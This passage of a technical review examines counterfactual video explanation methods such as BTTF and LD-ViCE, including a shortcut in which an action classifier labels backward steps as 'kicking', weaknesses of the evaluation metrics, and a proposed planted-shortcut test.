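which equals BTTF's flip rate. With 15 denoising steps per draw, this would take at most 180 runs of the denoiser instead of 12,000. It would also use no gradients, which makes adversarial perturbations unlikely.

The experiment supports starting from pure noise and a first frame, since the generator can produce new movements when it isn't tied to the old path, but it doesn't show that finding them requires 1,500 gradient updates. The search matters more for faces and actions, because a random continuation would often change far more than the target class requires.

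### Kicking without a kick

The most striking result is A-swinR's shortcut for the class "kicking". In the counterfactuals generated for this class, people consistently stepped backwards and never kicked. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the training clips in which a second person dodges the kick.

The generated videos prove that A-swinR can return "kicking" for a video that contains no kick. The training clips make the proposed reason plausible, because a dodge often accompanies a kick in them, and a classifier could learn to use the dodge as a shortcut.

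It is less certain that the backward step caused the label, because a faint pattern in the video could have contributed. Adversarial training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the attack still lowers A-swinR's accuracy from 54.2% to 35.8%, a loss of about a third of its correct answers.

The choice of movement may also come from the generator. It was trained on the same clips as the classifier, which include many people dodging kicks. Perhaps a real kick would raise the probability of "kicking" just as much, but the search found a backward step first because the generator produces one more readily from the given first frame. In that case, the videos would show only one of the two movements that the classifier responds to.

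The sidestep in the cheering example raises another doubt, because it shows that BTTF can add a movement the flip doesn't need. That sidestep appeared without inversion, and Wang and colleagues advise using less inversion when the original and target classes are very different. They don't report how much they used for "kicking". An accidental movement probably wouldn't be a backward step every time, so the consistency of the result is evidence against an accident. That evidence would be stronger if they had reported how many clips they generated.

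The conclusion of *Back to the Feature* describes the case as a mistake by a state-of-the-art classifier. That description fits the network design, but this particular classifier gets almost half of its test clips wrong. It has probably learned some poor cues, and a more accurate classifier might not have this one.

The suspected shortcut still needs a test on real footage. One could film people stepping backwards, forwards and sideways without kicking, and count how often A-swinR returns "kicking" for each direction. A high rate only for backward steps would confirm the shortcut without involving the generator. An easier check would use the existing test set. Among clips of other actions, those that A-swinR wrongly labels "kicking" should contain more backward steps than the rest.

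### A control for the size of the change

Comparing backward steps with sideways steps matters because any large movement might change an unreliable classifier's prediction. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) includes a similar control in related work on anomaly detectors, which score how unusual each moment of a video is, for instance in security camera footage of a robbery.

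Their system, ETU, alters a clip's features, the numbers that the detectors take as input, rather than generating footage. One network describes the clip as a graph of who is present, what they do and what results. A diffusion model then regenerates the features with part of the graph missing. This generator is trained without the detectors, which all receive the same altered features. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev measure the effect in AUC points, where 100 means that a detector ranks every unusual frame above every ordinary one and 50 is chance.

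On UCF-Crime, a collection of security camera footage, removing every chain of events that leads to an outcome lowered six detectors' scores by 4.2 to 6.8 points. To test whether any deletion of that size would have the same effect, Wang et al. removed equally many parts of the graph at random. The resulting changes ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.5. The random deletion moved the features about as far, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference.

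They also trained a version of the generator to make the important deletions stand out. With that generator, removing the outcomes had a clearly larger effect than a random deletion on only one of the six detectors, and a clearly smaller effect on two. Training a generator to produce a contrast can therefore make a detector's response hard to interpret. BTTF doesn't train its generator this way, but it searches until the classifier responds, so it also needs a control.

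One weakness of ETU is that its graph encoder was trained to treat outcomes as special. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev removed that part of the training, the two kinds of deletion had the same small effect. Their result also describes a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, so it can't explain its output for a single clip.

The equivalent control for A-swinR would start from the same first frame and move the same person equally far in another direction. If "kicking" became more probable only when the person moved backwards, neither the size of the movement nor the use of generated footage could explain the increase.

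### What the first frame rules out

BTTF can't change the opening scene, so if a classifier returns "diving" because of a swimming pool visible in the first frame, BTTF can't show what the classifier would return without the pool. The same goes for someone's age or clothing, the furniture, and a broadcaster's logo. Image methods such as LDCE are better suited to finding these shortcuts, while BTTF can find shortcuts in what happens after the first frame.

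People and objects can still enter later, but the generator has to bring them in plausibly. Wang and colleagues give "salute" and "hugging" as an example of very different classes, because a salute involves one person and a hug involves two. Turning a salute into a hug requires a second person to enter the picture within four seconds.

The first frame also constrains the counterfactual when it already shows the original class. If a face is angry from the start, the counterfactual has to show it angry at first and then sad. E-swin may respond differently to this change than to a face that is sad throughout, and BTTF can't generate a video of a face that is sad throughout for comparison.

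On the other hand, the first frame doesn't rule out the events that LD-ViCE failed to produce. A glass on a dry table can overflow in a later frame, and a straw can start whole and then break. Wang and colleagues didn't test BTTF on Something-Something, so we don't know whether their search would find a real spill or only a fuller glass, as LD-ViCE did.

The amount of inversion also affects the explanation. Wang and colleagues used 40 updates for faces, none for shapes, and 0 to 40 for actions, where they set the number by hand according to how different the two classes seemed. More inversion keeps the counterfactual closer to the original, so a person's judgment of the classes partly determines how much the video changes. The choice of distance function similarly shaped the result in Wachter and colleagues' law student example.

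The limitations Wang and colleagues list for their method include the manual settings, the computing time and the need to fine-tune a generator for each type of footage. They hope to automate the settings and build generators that cover several types.

### Methods since BTTF

Few researchers seem to have followed up on this work so far. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev cite only LD-ViCE and BTTF as counterfactual methods for video, and newer classifier-guided methods, such as CLEAR by Zeng and colleagues, still work on single images. The one apparent exception from 2026 is *Adaptive-Guided Latent Diffusion for Video Counterfactual Explanations with Multi-Scale Perceptual Refinement*, a preprint by Ping and Wen that has not been peer reviewed.

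Their method, AG-LDM-CE, follows LD-ViCE and not BTTF. The target model's gradient guides every denoising step, and the main new idea is to vary the strength of guidance. It should be strong while the model's output is far from the target and weak once the output is close, so that the last steps can restore realistic detail. This is sensible, because constant guidance can keep adding changes after the label has flipped. But the formula that Ping and Wen give as an example is

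$$\lambda(t)=\lambda_{\max}\exp(-\alpha L)+\lambda_{\min},$$

where L is the loss, which is large when the output is far from the target. With λ_max = 1, λ_min = 0.1 and α = 1, the strength is 1.1 when the loss is zero and only 0.15 when the loss is 3. This is the opposite of what they describe.

The second new idea in AG-LDM-CE is to refine the result by comparing features of the guided and unguided videos from several layers of the decoder, whereas LD-ViCE compares their pixels. This means AG-LDM-CE can in principle keep a faint change that covers a whole nose. It also fills the remaining areas from the unguided video instead of the original clip, which would prevent encoder error from distorting the result.

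On heart ultrasound, Ping and Wen report that refinement lowered the average error from 0.48 to 0.45 points, whereas it raised LD-ViCE's error considerably. This comparison is weak evidence that encoder error caused much of LD-ViCE's increase, because the numbers are doubtful and the two methods also select different areas to restore.

R² is usually calculated as one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the requested values. One version of AG-LDM-CE has a root mean squared error of 1.85 and an R² of 0.96, which implies that the requested values had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Another version has an error of 1.05 and an R² of 1.00, which implies a standard deviation of at least 14.8. If both versions received the same requests, as one would expect in an ablation, these figures can't all be right.

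Several references are also wrong. The reference for the competing guidance methods leads to a collection of text prompts for image generators, and the one for the video classifier VideoMAE leads to a paper about training a language model cheaply. Ping and Wen announce an analysis of action videos that the preprint doesn't contain.

Even if the reported figures are taken at face value, AG-LDM-CE has a lower flip rate on faces (0.989), has a higher error on ultrasound and takes longer to generate a video (19 seconds per heart video) than Varshney and colleagues report for the latest version of LD-ViCE.

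Ping and Wen also asked 50 people to compare face videos from AG-LDM-CE with those from an LD-ViCE variant. When asked which video better reflected the smallest change needed to alter the prediction, people chose AG-LDM-CE's 63.8% of the time. Viewers can judge which video changes less, but they can't tell from the footage which changes the classifier needed.

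## How to tell whether a generated video explains the classifier

A comparison by Wang and colleagues casts doubt on the usual scores, including their own. They tested BTTF and a standard adversarial attack, which changes the pixels directly and needs no generator, on their emotion classifier, E-swin, and the attack scored better on every metric.

| Method | Flip rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | FVD |
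|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| BTTF | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 19.03 | 275.44 |

BTTF's videos show a face with a different expression. The attacked clips look like the originals with a little noise, so a viewer can't learn from them what E-swin relies on.

### Why the attack wins

The attack has a high flip rate because it can change every pixel freely, and E-swin has no resistance to such changes. BTTF can only use videos its generator can make.

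SSIM and LPIPS compare matching frames of the original and generated videos. If the attack kept to the limit from the robustness test, it changed a typical pixel value by at most 1.4 brightness levels out of 255. With the usual constants in the formula, such noise gives an SSIM of about 0.97 on a blank wall and over 0.99 on anything with moderate texture. LPIPS also changes little, because its features come from another network, AlexNet, and the attack targets E-swin. BTTF scores worse on both measures because it moves the mouth and eyebrows, as it should.

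FID and FVD are meant to measure realism, but here they measure distance from the original clips. The attacked clips are near-copies of the originals, so their distance is almost zero. BTTF's videos differ from the originals partly because the generator adds its own texture and partly because the faces move differently. Both differences worsen the FVD score, even though the user asked for the new movement.

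The metrics are still unreliable when the classifier is robust. In one example with A-swinR, the adversarially trained action classifier, the attack again had better SSIM and LPIPS scores and a higher target-class probability.

For still images, Oueslati and colleagues rule out adversarial perturbations by requiring plausibility. The definition is reasonable, but the attack on E-swin got a nearly perfect score on FID, the usual proxy for plausibility.

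Wang and colleagues call for new metrics that match people's sense of what is plausible in a video. The attacked clips look like real footage, so people would probably find them plausible too. Asking people whether the video shows the target class would catch the attack. But that test would also reject the backward step that A-swinR labels "kicking", which is the most useful counterfactual in the paper.

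The underlying problem is that no measure in the table tests whether the visible change caused the flip.

### Planting a shortcut

A more direct test uses a classifier known to rely on a particular cue. The researcher adds an artificial shortcut to the training data, confirms that the classifier uses it, and then checks whether the explanation reveals it.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, used still-image datasets in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the class. Their Square dataset shows a square on a plain background. The square's brightness defines the class, but the background's brightness correlates with it in the training data, and the classifier learns to use the background because it covers more pixels. They also pasted a copyright tag into the corner of celebrity portraits so that the tag correlated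 with smiling.

They compared four diffusion methods: DiME, the faster FastDiME, a method called ACE, and their own SCE. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Square: flip rate | Square: background score | Tag: flip rate | Tag: flips a second model confirms | Tag: errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 36.7 | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 0.0 | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 7.4 | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
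| SCE | 100.0 | 103.9 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 |

The background score is the share of successful counterfactuals that changed the background, divided by the share that should have changed it. DiME flipped the classifier's decision on almost a third of the Square images, but its counterfactuals never revealed that the classifier relied on the background, so someone who looked only at them would have missed this shortcut.

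For the last column, a simulated user who knows the right answers sorts the counterfactuals, and the classifier is retrained on the sorted set. The column gives the share of the classifier's errors that this removes on test images without the artificial correlation. DiME's flip rate on the tagged portraits was nearly as high as SCE's, but its counterfactuals barely helped repair the classifier.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FastDiME, planted a shortcut in the training data of three classifiers that recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. In the three training sets, 100%, 75% and 50% of the patients with an enlarged heart also had a pacemaker. A generator then added or removed the pacemaker in new X-rays, guided by a separate network that recognises pacemakers.

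The edit changed the three classifiers' outputs by 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 on average, which correctly ranks them by bias. The ranking was also correct for chest drains, for ruler marks on photographs of skin, and for smiles as a shortcut to age. But the third classifier's output changed by 0.12 even though it had no planted correlation to learn. When Weng and colleagues kept the sign of each change, removing a pacemaker shifted that classifier's output by only 0.01 on average, against 0.40 for the most biased classifier. Most of the 0.12 therefore came from increases and decreases that cancelled out, so a single edited image could easily have misled someone.

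This experiment shows that researchers can measure how much a classifier depends on a known shortcut by editing the shortcut. The researchers chose to edit the pacemaker, so the experiment doesn't test whether an explanation would have revealed it to someone who didn't suspect it.

No published study seems to have planted a shortcut in a video classifier to test counterfactual videos. The Shape-Moving clips come closest, since only direction separates their classes, but the published scores don't measure direction. The "kicking" shortcut wasn't planted, so nobody knows for certain what the right explanation was.

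### Scoring with a second model

The column of confirmed flips in the table comes from a test that takes fewer resources. Bender and colleagues train a new network to imitate the target classifier, starting from different random weights, and check whether the counterfactual changes the copy's label too. The copy should learn the same features and shortcuts as the original, but it shouldn't respond to patterns that work only on the original's weights.

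DiME flipped 88.5% of the tagged portraits, but the copy gave the same result for only 12.4% of those flips, or about 11% of all attempts. On untagged portraits, the copy gave the same result for 91% of DiME's flips. The same method can therefore work well on one classifier and badly on another that does nearly the same task, so good results on a single classifier are not enough reason to trust a video method.

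SCE has an advantage in this test because it follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the target classifier, which makes agreement with another copy less surprising. Its pictures may also show what the smoothed copy relies on rather than what the target classifier does, and a similar objection applies to Kanehira and colleagues' explanation model. SCE also doesn't lead on every task. ACE had more confirmed flips on the ordinary smile task (98.0% against 92.6%), and only 63.9% of SCE's flips were confirmed when the classifier for the tagged portraits was a vision transformer.

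A copy that shares the target's shortcuts can't be used to distinguish a shortcut from a proper reason. That requires a reference model trained on data without the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model, or a person, to sort counterfactuals into true ones, which change the feature that defines the class, and false ones, which flip the classifier's prediction without changing that feature. The method then adds the false ones to the training data with the original label.

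The word "false" is unfortunate, because these explanations are often the most informative. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that a change to a non-causal feature may indicate that the model has learned a shortcut. But an adversarial perturbation would also count as false, so the reference model alone can't distinguish it from a shortcut, though using both models together could.

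| Copy of the target | Reference model | Most likely reason for the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | The video shows the target class |
| Flips | Doesn't flip | A shortcut |
| Doesn't flip | Doesn't flip | An adversarial perturbation |
| Doesn't flip | Flips | The copy imitates the target badly |

These reasons are likely but not certain, because some adversarial perturbations work on several networks, especially when one was trained to imitate another. For actions and emotions, a person can replace the reference model, for example by judging whether the clip shows a kick. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Varshney and colleagues report scores from a copy of their target models. They could add this test without generating new videos, which matters for BTTF because it takes two hours per clip.

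### Changing the generator

A visible change in a generated video may come from the generator's biases rather than from the classifier. One way to check is to use two generators to explain the same decision and see which changes appear in both videos.

Varshney and colleagues did part of this when they ran LD-ViCE without fine-tuning its generator. On faces, flip rate and SSIM stayed the same, and FVD rose from 28.1 to 35.5. These scores don't show whether the two versions changed the same parts of the face. An obvious check is whether the reddened noses in the "sad" videos appear only after fine-tuning. If they do, they probably come from the generator's training clips.

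The two versions also share an architecture, an encoder and CogVideoX's pretraining. A stronger test would use an unrelated generator, such as the Wan-I2V model behind BTTF. Neither team reports trying a second generator.

Even a change that appears with every generator may not come from the classifier. Two generators trained on large collections of video will both have learned that crying people have red noses. Swapping the classifier too helps identify the source. If the same generator, given the same clip, adds a red nose with one emotion classifier but not with another, the difference must come from the classifiers.

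Removing the generator altogether is a poor alternative. When Bender and colleagues took the diffusion model out of SCE, the flip rate on Square fell from 100% to 48.5%, and the share of flips that the copy confirmed fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. Without the generator, the search evidently found many more adversarial perturbations.

### Asking people to predict the classifier

If an explanation tells people how a classifier works, they should be able to predict its answers on clips they haven't seen. Most user studies of visual counterfactuals test something easier. Ping and Wen's 50 viewers compared videos and judged which changed less. Goyal and colleagues' students learned to tell birds apart rather than to predict a classifier's mistakes.

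Researchers already test whether explanations help predict a language model's behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) pairs a question and the model's answer with a related follow-up question. A judge, either a person or another language model, tries to predict the model's answer to the follow-up, with or without seeing the model's explanation of its first answer. The improvement in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps.

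No published study seems to have tested whether counterfactual videos help viewers predict a classifier's output. The choice of classifier would matter a great deal in such a test. E-swin is almost always right, so a viewer could ignore every explanation, name the acted emotion, and predict its output almost perfectly. A-swinR makes enough mistakes that explanations could improve viewers' predictions. For example, a viewer who had learned about the backward step might correctly predict that A-swinR would output "kicking" for a clip in which nobody kicks.

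In a reasonable study, everyone would watch the same 20 clips with A-swinR's labels. One group would also watch a counterfactual video for each clip, and the other would watch 20 more ordinary clips with their labels, because any extra example can teach people something. Both groups would then predict A-swinR's labels for new clips, half of which it gets wrong. BTTF would take about 40 hours to make the counterfactuals, so computing time isn't a good reason to skip the study.

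Bender and colleagues prefer a simulated user to human participants because people may favour explanations that match their expectations. This is a fair criticism of studies that ask people for opinions, but if people are asked to predict the classifier's output, their answers can be marked right or wrong whatever they expected. Tests with a simulated user can measure whether counterfactuals help to repair a classifier, but not whether a person understood them.

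### A proposed test: the late mark

The following test is a proposal and has no results yet. It would give tube selection, LD-ViCE and BTTF the same task with a known right answer.

Suppose we randomly split 16-frame clips of people waving into two classes, X and Y, and paste a small white square into the bottom right corner of every Y clip, in frames 13 to 16 only. Nothing else separates the classes, so a classifier that does well on new clips must be using the square. To confirm this, we can paste the square into the last four frames of an unmarked clip and see whether the label changes from X to Y. Pasting it into the first four frames instead would show whether the timing matters.

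The next step is to train a second classifier in the same way, but with the square in the top left corner. Fine-tuning the generators on clips with a square in either corner, both or neither lets them learn to draw both marks without a bias toward either. A good explanation should identify the bottom right square for the first classifier and the top left square for the second.

| Method | What it could show | What would count against it |
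|---|---|---|
| Tube selection | In a clip with both squares, a tube over the one that the classifier uses | A tube over the person, or the same tube for both classifiers |
| LD-ViCE | The right square appearing in an X clip or disappearing from a Y clip | A flip with no visible change in that corner, or the same square for both classifiers |
| BTTF | A continuation of an X clip in which the right square appears late | A flip with a new arm movement and no square |

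Tube selection also needs "white square" on its list of attributes. Any tube it returned for an unmarked clip would be wrong, because the missing square is the reason for the label.

LD-ViCE should run without a text prompt, so that only the classifier's guidance can steer it toward adding the square. Its encoder compresses time, so the test should allow for the square appearing a few frames early. With LD-ViCE, one can also put the counterfactual's corner into the unguided video and see whether the label is still Y, then put the unguided video's corner into the counterfactual and see whether the label returns to X. If the first video gets Y and the second gets X, the visible square caused the flip. If the second gets Y, something outside the corner was enough to cause it.

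The square appears late because BTTF keeps the first frame and couldn't remove a square that was already there. Only the change from X to Y is informative for BTTF, because many random continuations of a Y clip's first frame would have no square and would be classified as X without any search.

BTTF's colour penalty could also make the test misleading. Suppose the square covers 1% of a mid-grey frame, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the Gram matrix averages over pixels. Turning the square from grey to white in four of the 16 frames then adds about 1.4 to the loss. Raising the probability of Y from 0.01 to nearly 1 subtracts 4.6, so drawing the square lowers the total loss. A square that covers 4% of the frame would add 22.5, so drawing it would raise the total loss. If BTTF fails to draw a large square, that might show only that the penalty was too strong.

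A harder version puts a square in every clip, in frames 5 to 8 for X and frames 13 to 16 for Y. No single frame is enough to identify the class, and a counterfactual for an X clip has to remove the early square and add a late one. Tube selection could highlight the square in an X clip, but it couldn't show that the same square would indicate Y if it came later.

### What one flipped video proves

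If a method passes all of these tests, it has turned a clip x that the classifier labelled A into a video x′ that the classifier labels B. This proves only that the changes between x and x′, taken together, were sufficient to change the classifier's label for this clip.

A generated video can change the classifier's prediction even if some of the edits were unnecessary. In Wang and colleagues' cheering example, the sidestep wasn't needed. To test one edit, a researcher has to undo it and leave the others in place. This is feasible for a mark in a corner but much harder for a sidestep, because the person's position in every later frame depends on it.

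A generated video that changes the classifier's label to B does not prove that its changes were the only way to reach B. SCE looks for several counterfactuals per image by blocking the changes it has already used. For a blond-hair classifier, it found that darkening the hair flipped the label, but so did changing features associated with being male or female. A method that stopped after the first result might have shown only the darker hair and missed the classifier's reliance on those other features.

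A feature that matters can also go unnoticed when another feature is enough to produce the same label. Imagine a classifier that returns "diving" when a clip contains a swimming pool or a somersault. In a clip with both, removing the pool doesn't change the label, so the pool looks irrelevant. A counterfactual that changes the label has to remove both, and it doesn't show the viewer that either one alone would have been enough.

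The changes are unlikely to be the smallest possible, although counterfactual explanations are usually defined that way. A gradient search stops at a change that works, and a smaller one may exist elsewhere. For E-swin, the adversarial attack found changes that are smaller by every measure in the opening table, so a visible counterfactual is almost certainly not the smallest one, nor should it be. Bender and colleagues make a similar point about a face on the border between smiling and serious. A clear change to the mouth is easier to understand than a faint combination of changes to unrelated pixels, even if the faint combination is closer to the original.

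Finally, one flipped video doesn't establish a general rule. A pool may be enough for "diving" in one clip but not in another. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) screens for general reliance on a cue by using examples in which the cue is present but the correct label is something else. For the pool, one would compare

$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\text{"diving"}\mid \text{pool, not a dive})$$

with the rate at which the classifier returns "diving" when there is no pool. If it did so for 6 of 40 clips with a pool and 8 of 400 without, the rates would be 15% and 2%. The standard test for two proportions gives z = 4.5, far above the usual threshold of 1.6, so chance would be a poor explanation.

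This comparison covers many clips, but it can't isolate the pool's effect, because clips with pools also tend to contain swimsuits and people jumping. A counterfactual can add the pool without changing anything else, but it covers only one clip. *UNMASK* therefore screens the cues first and generates counterfactuals only for those that pass.
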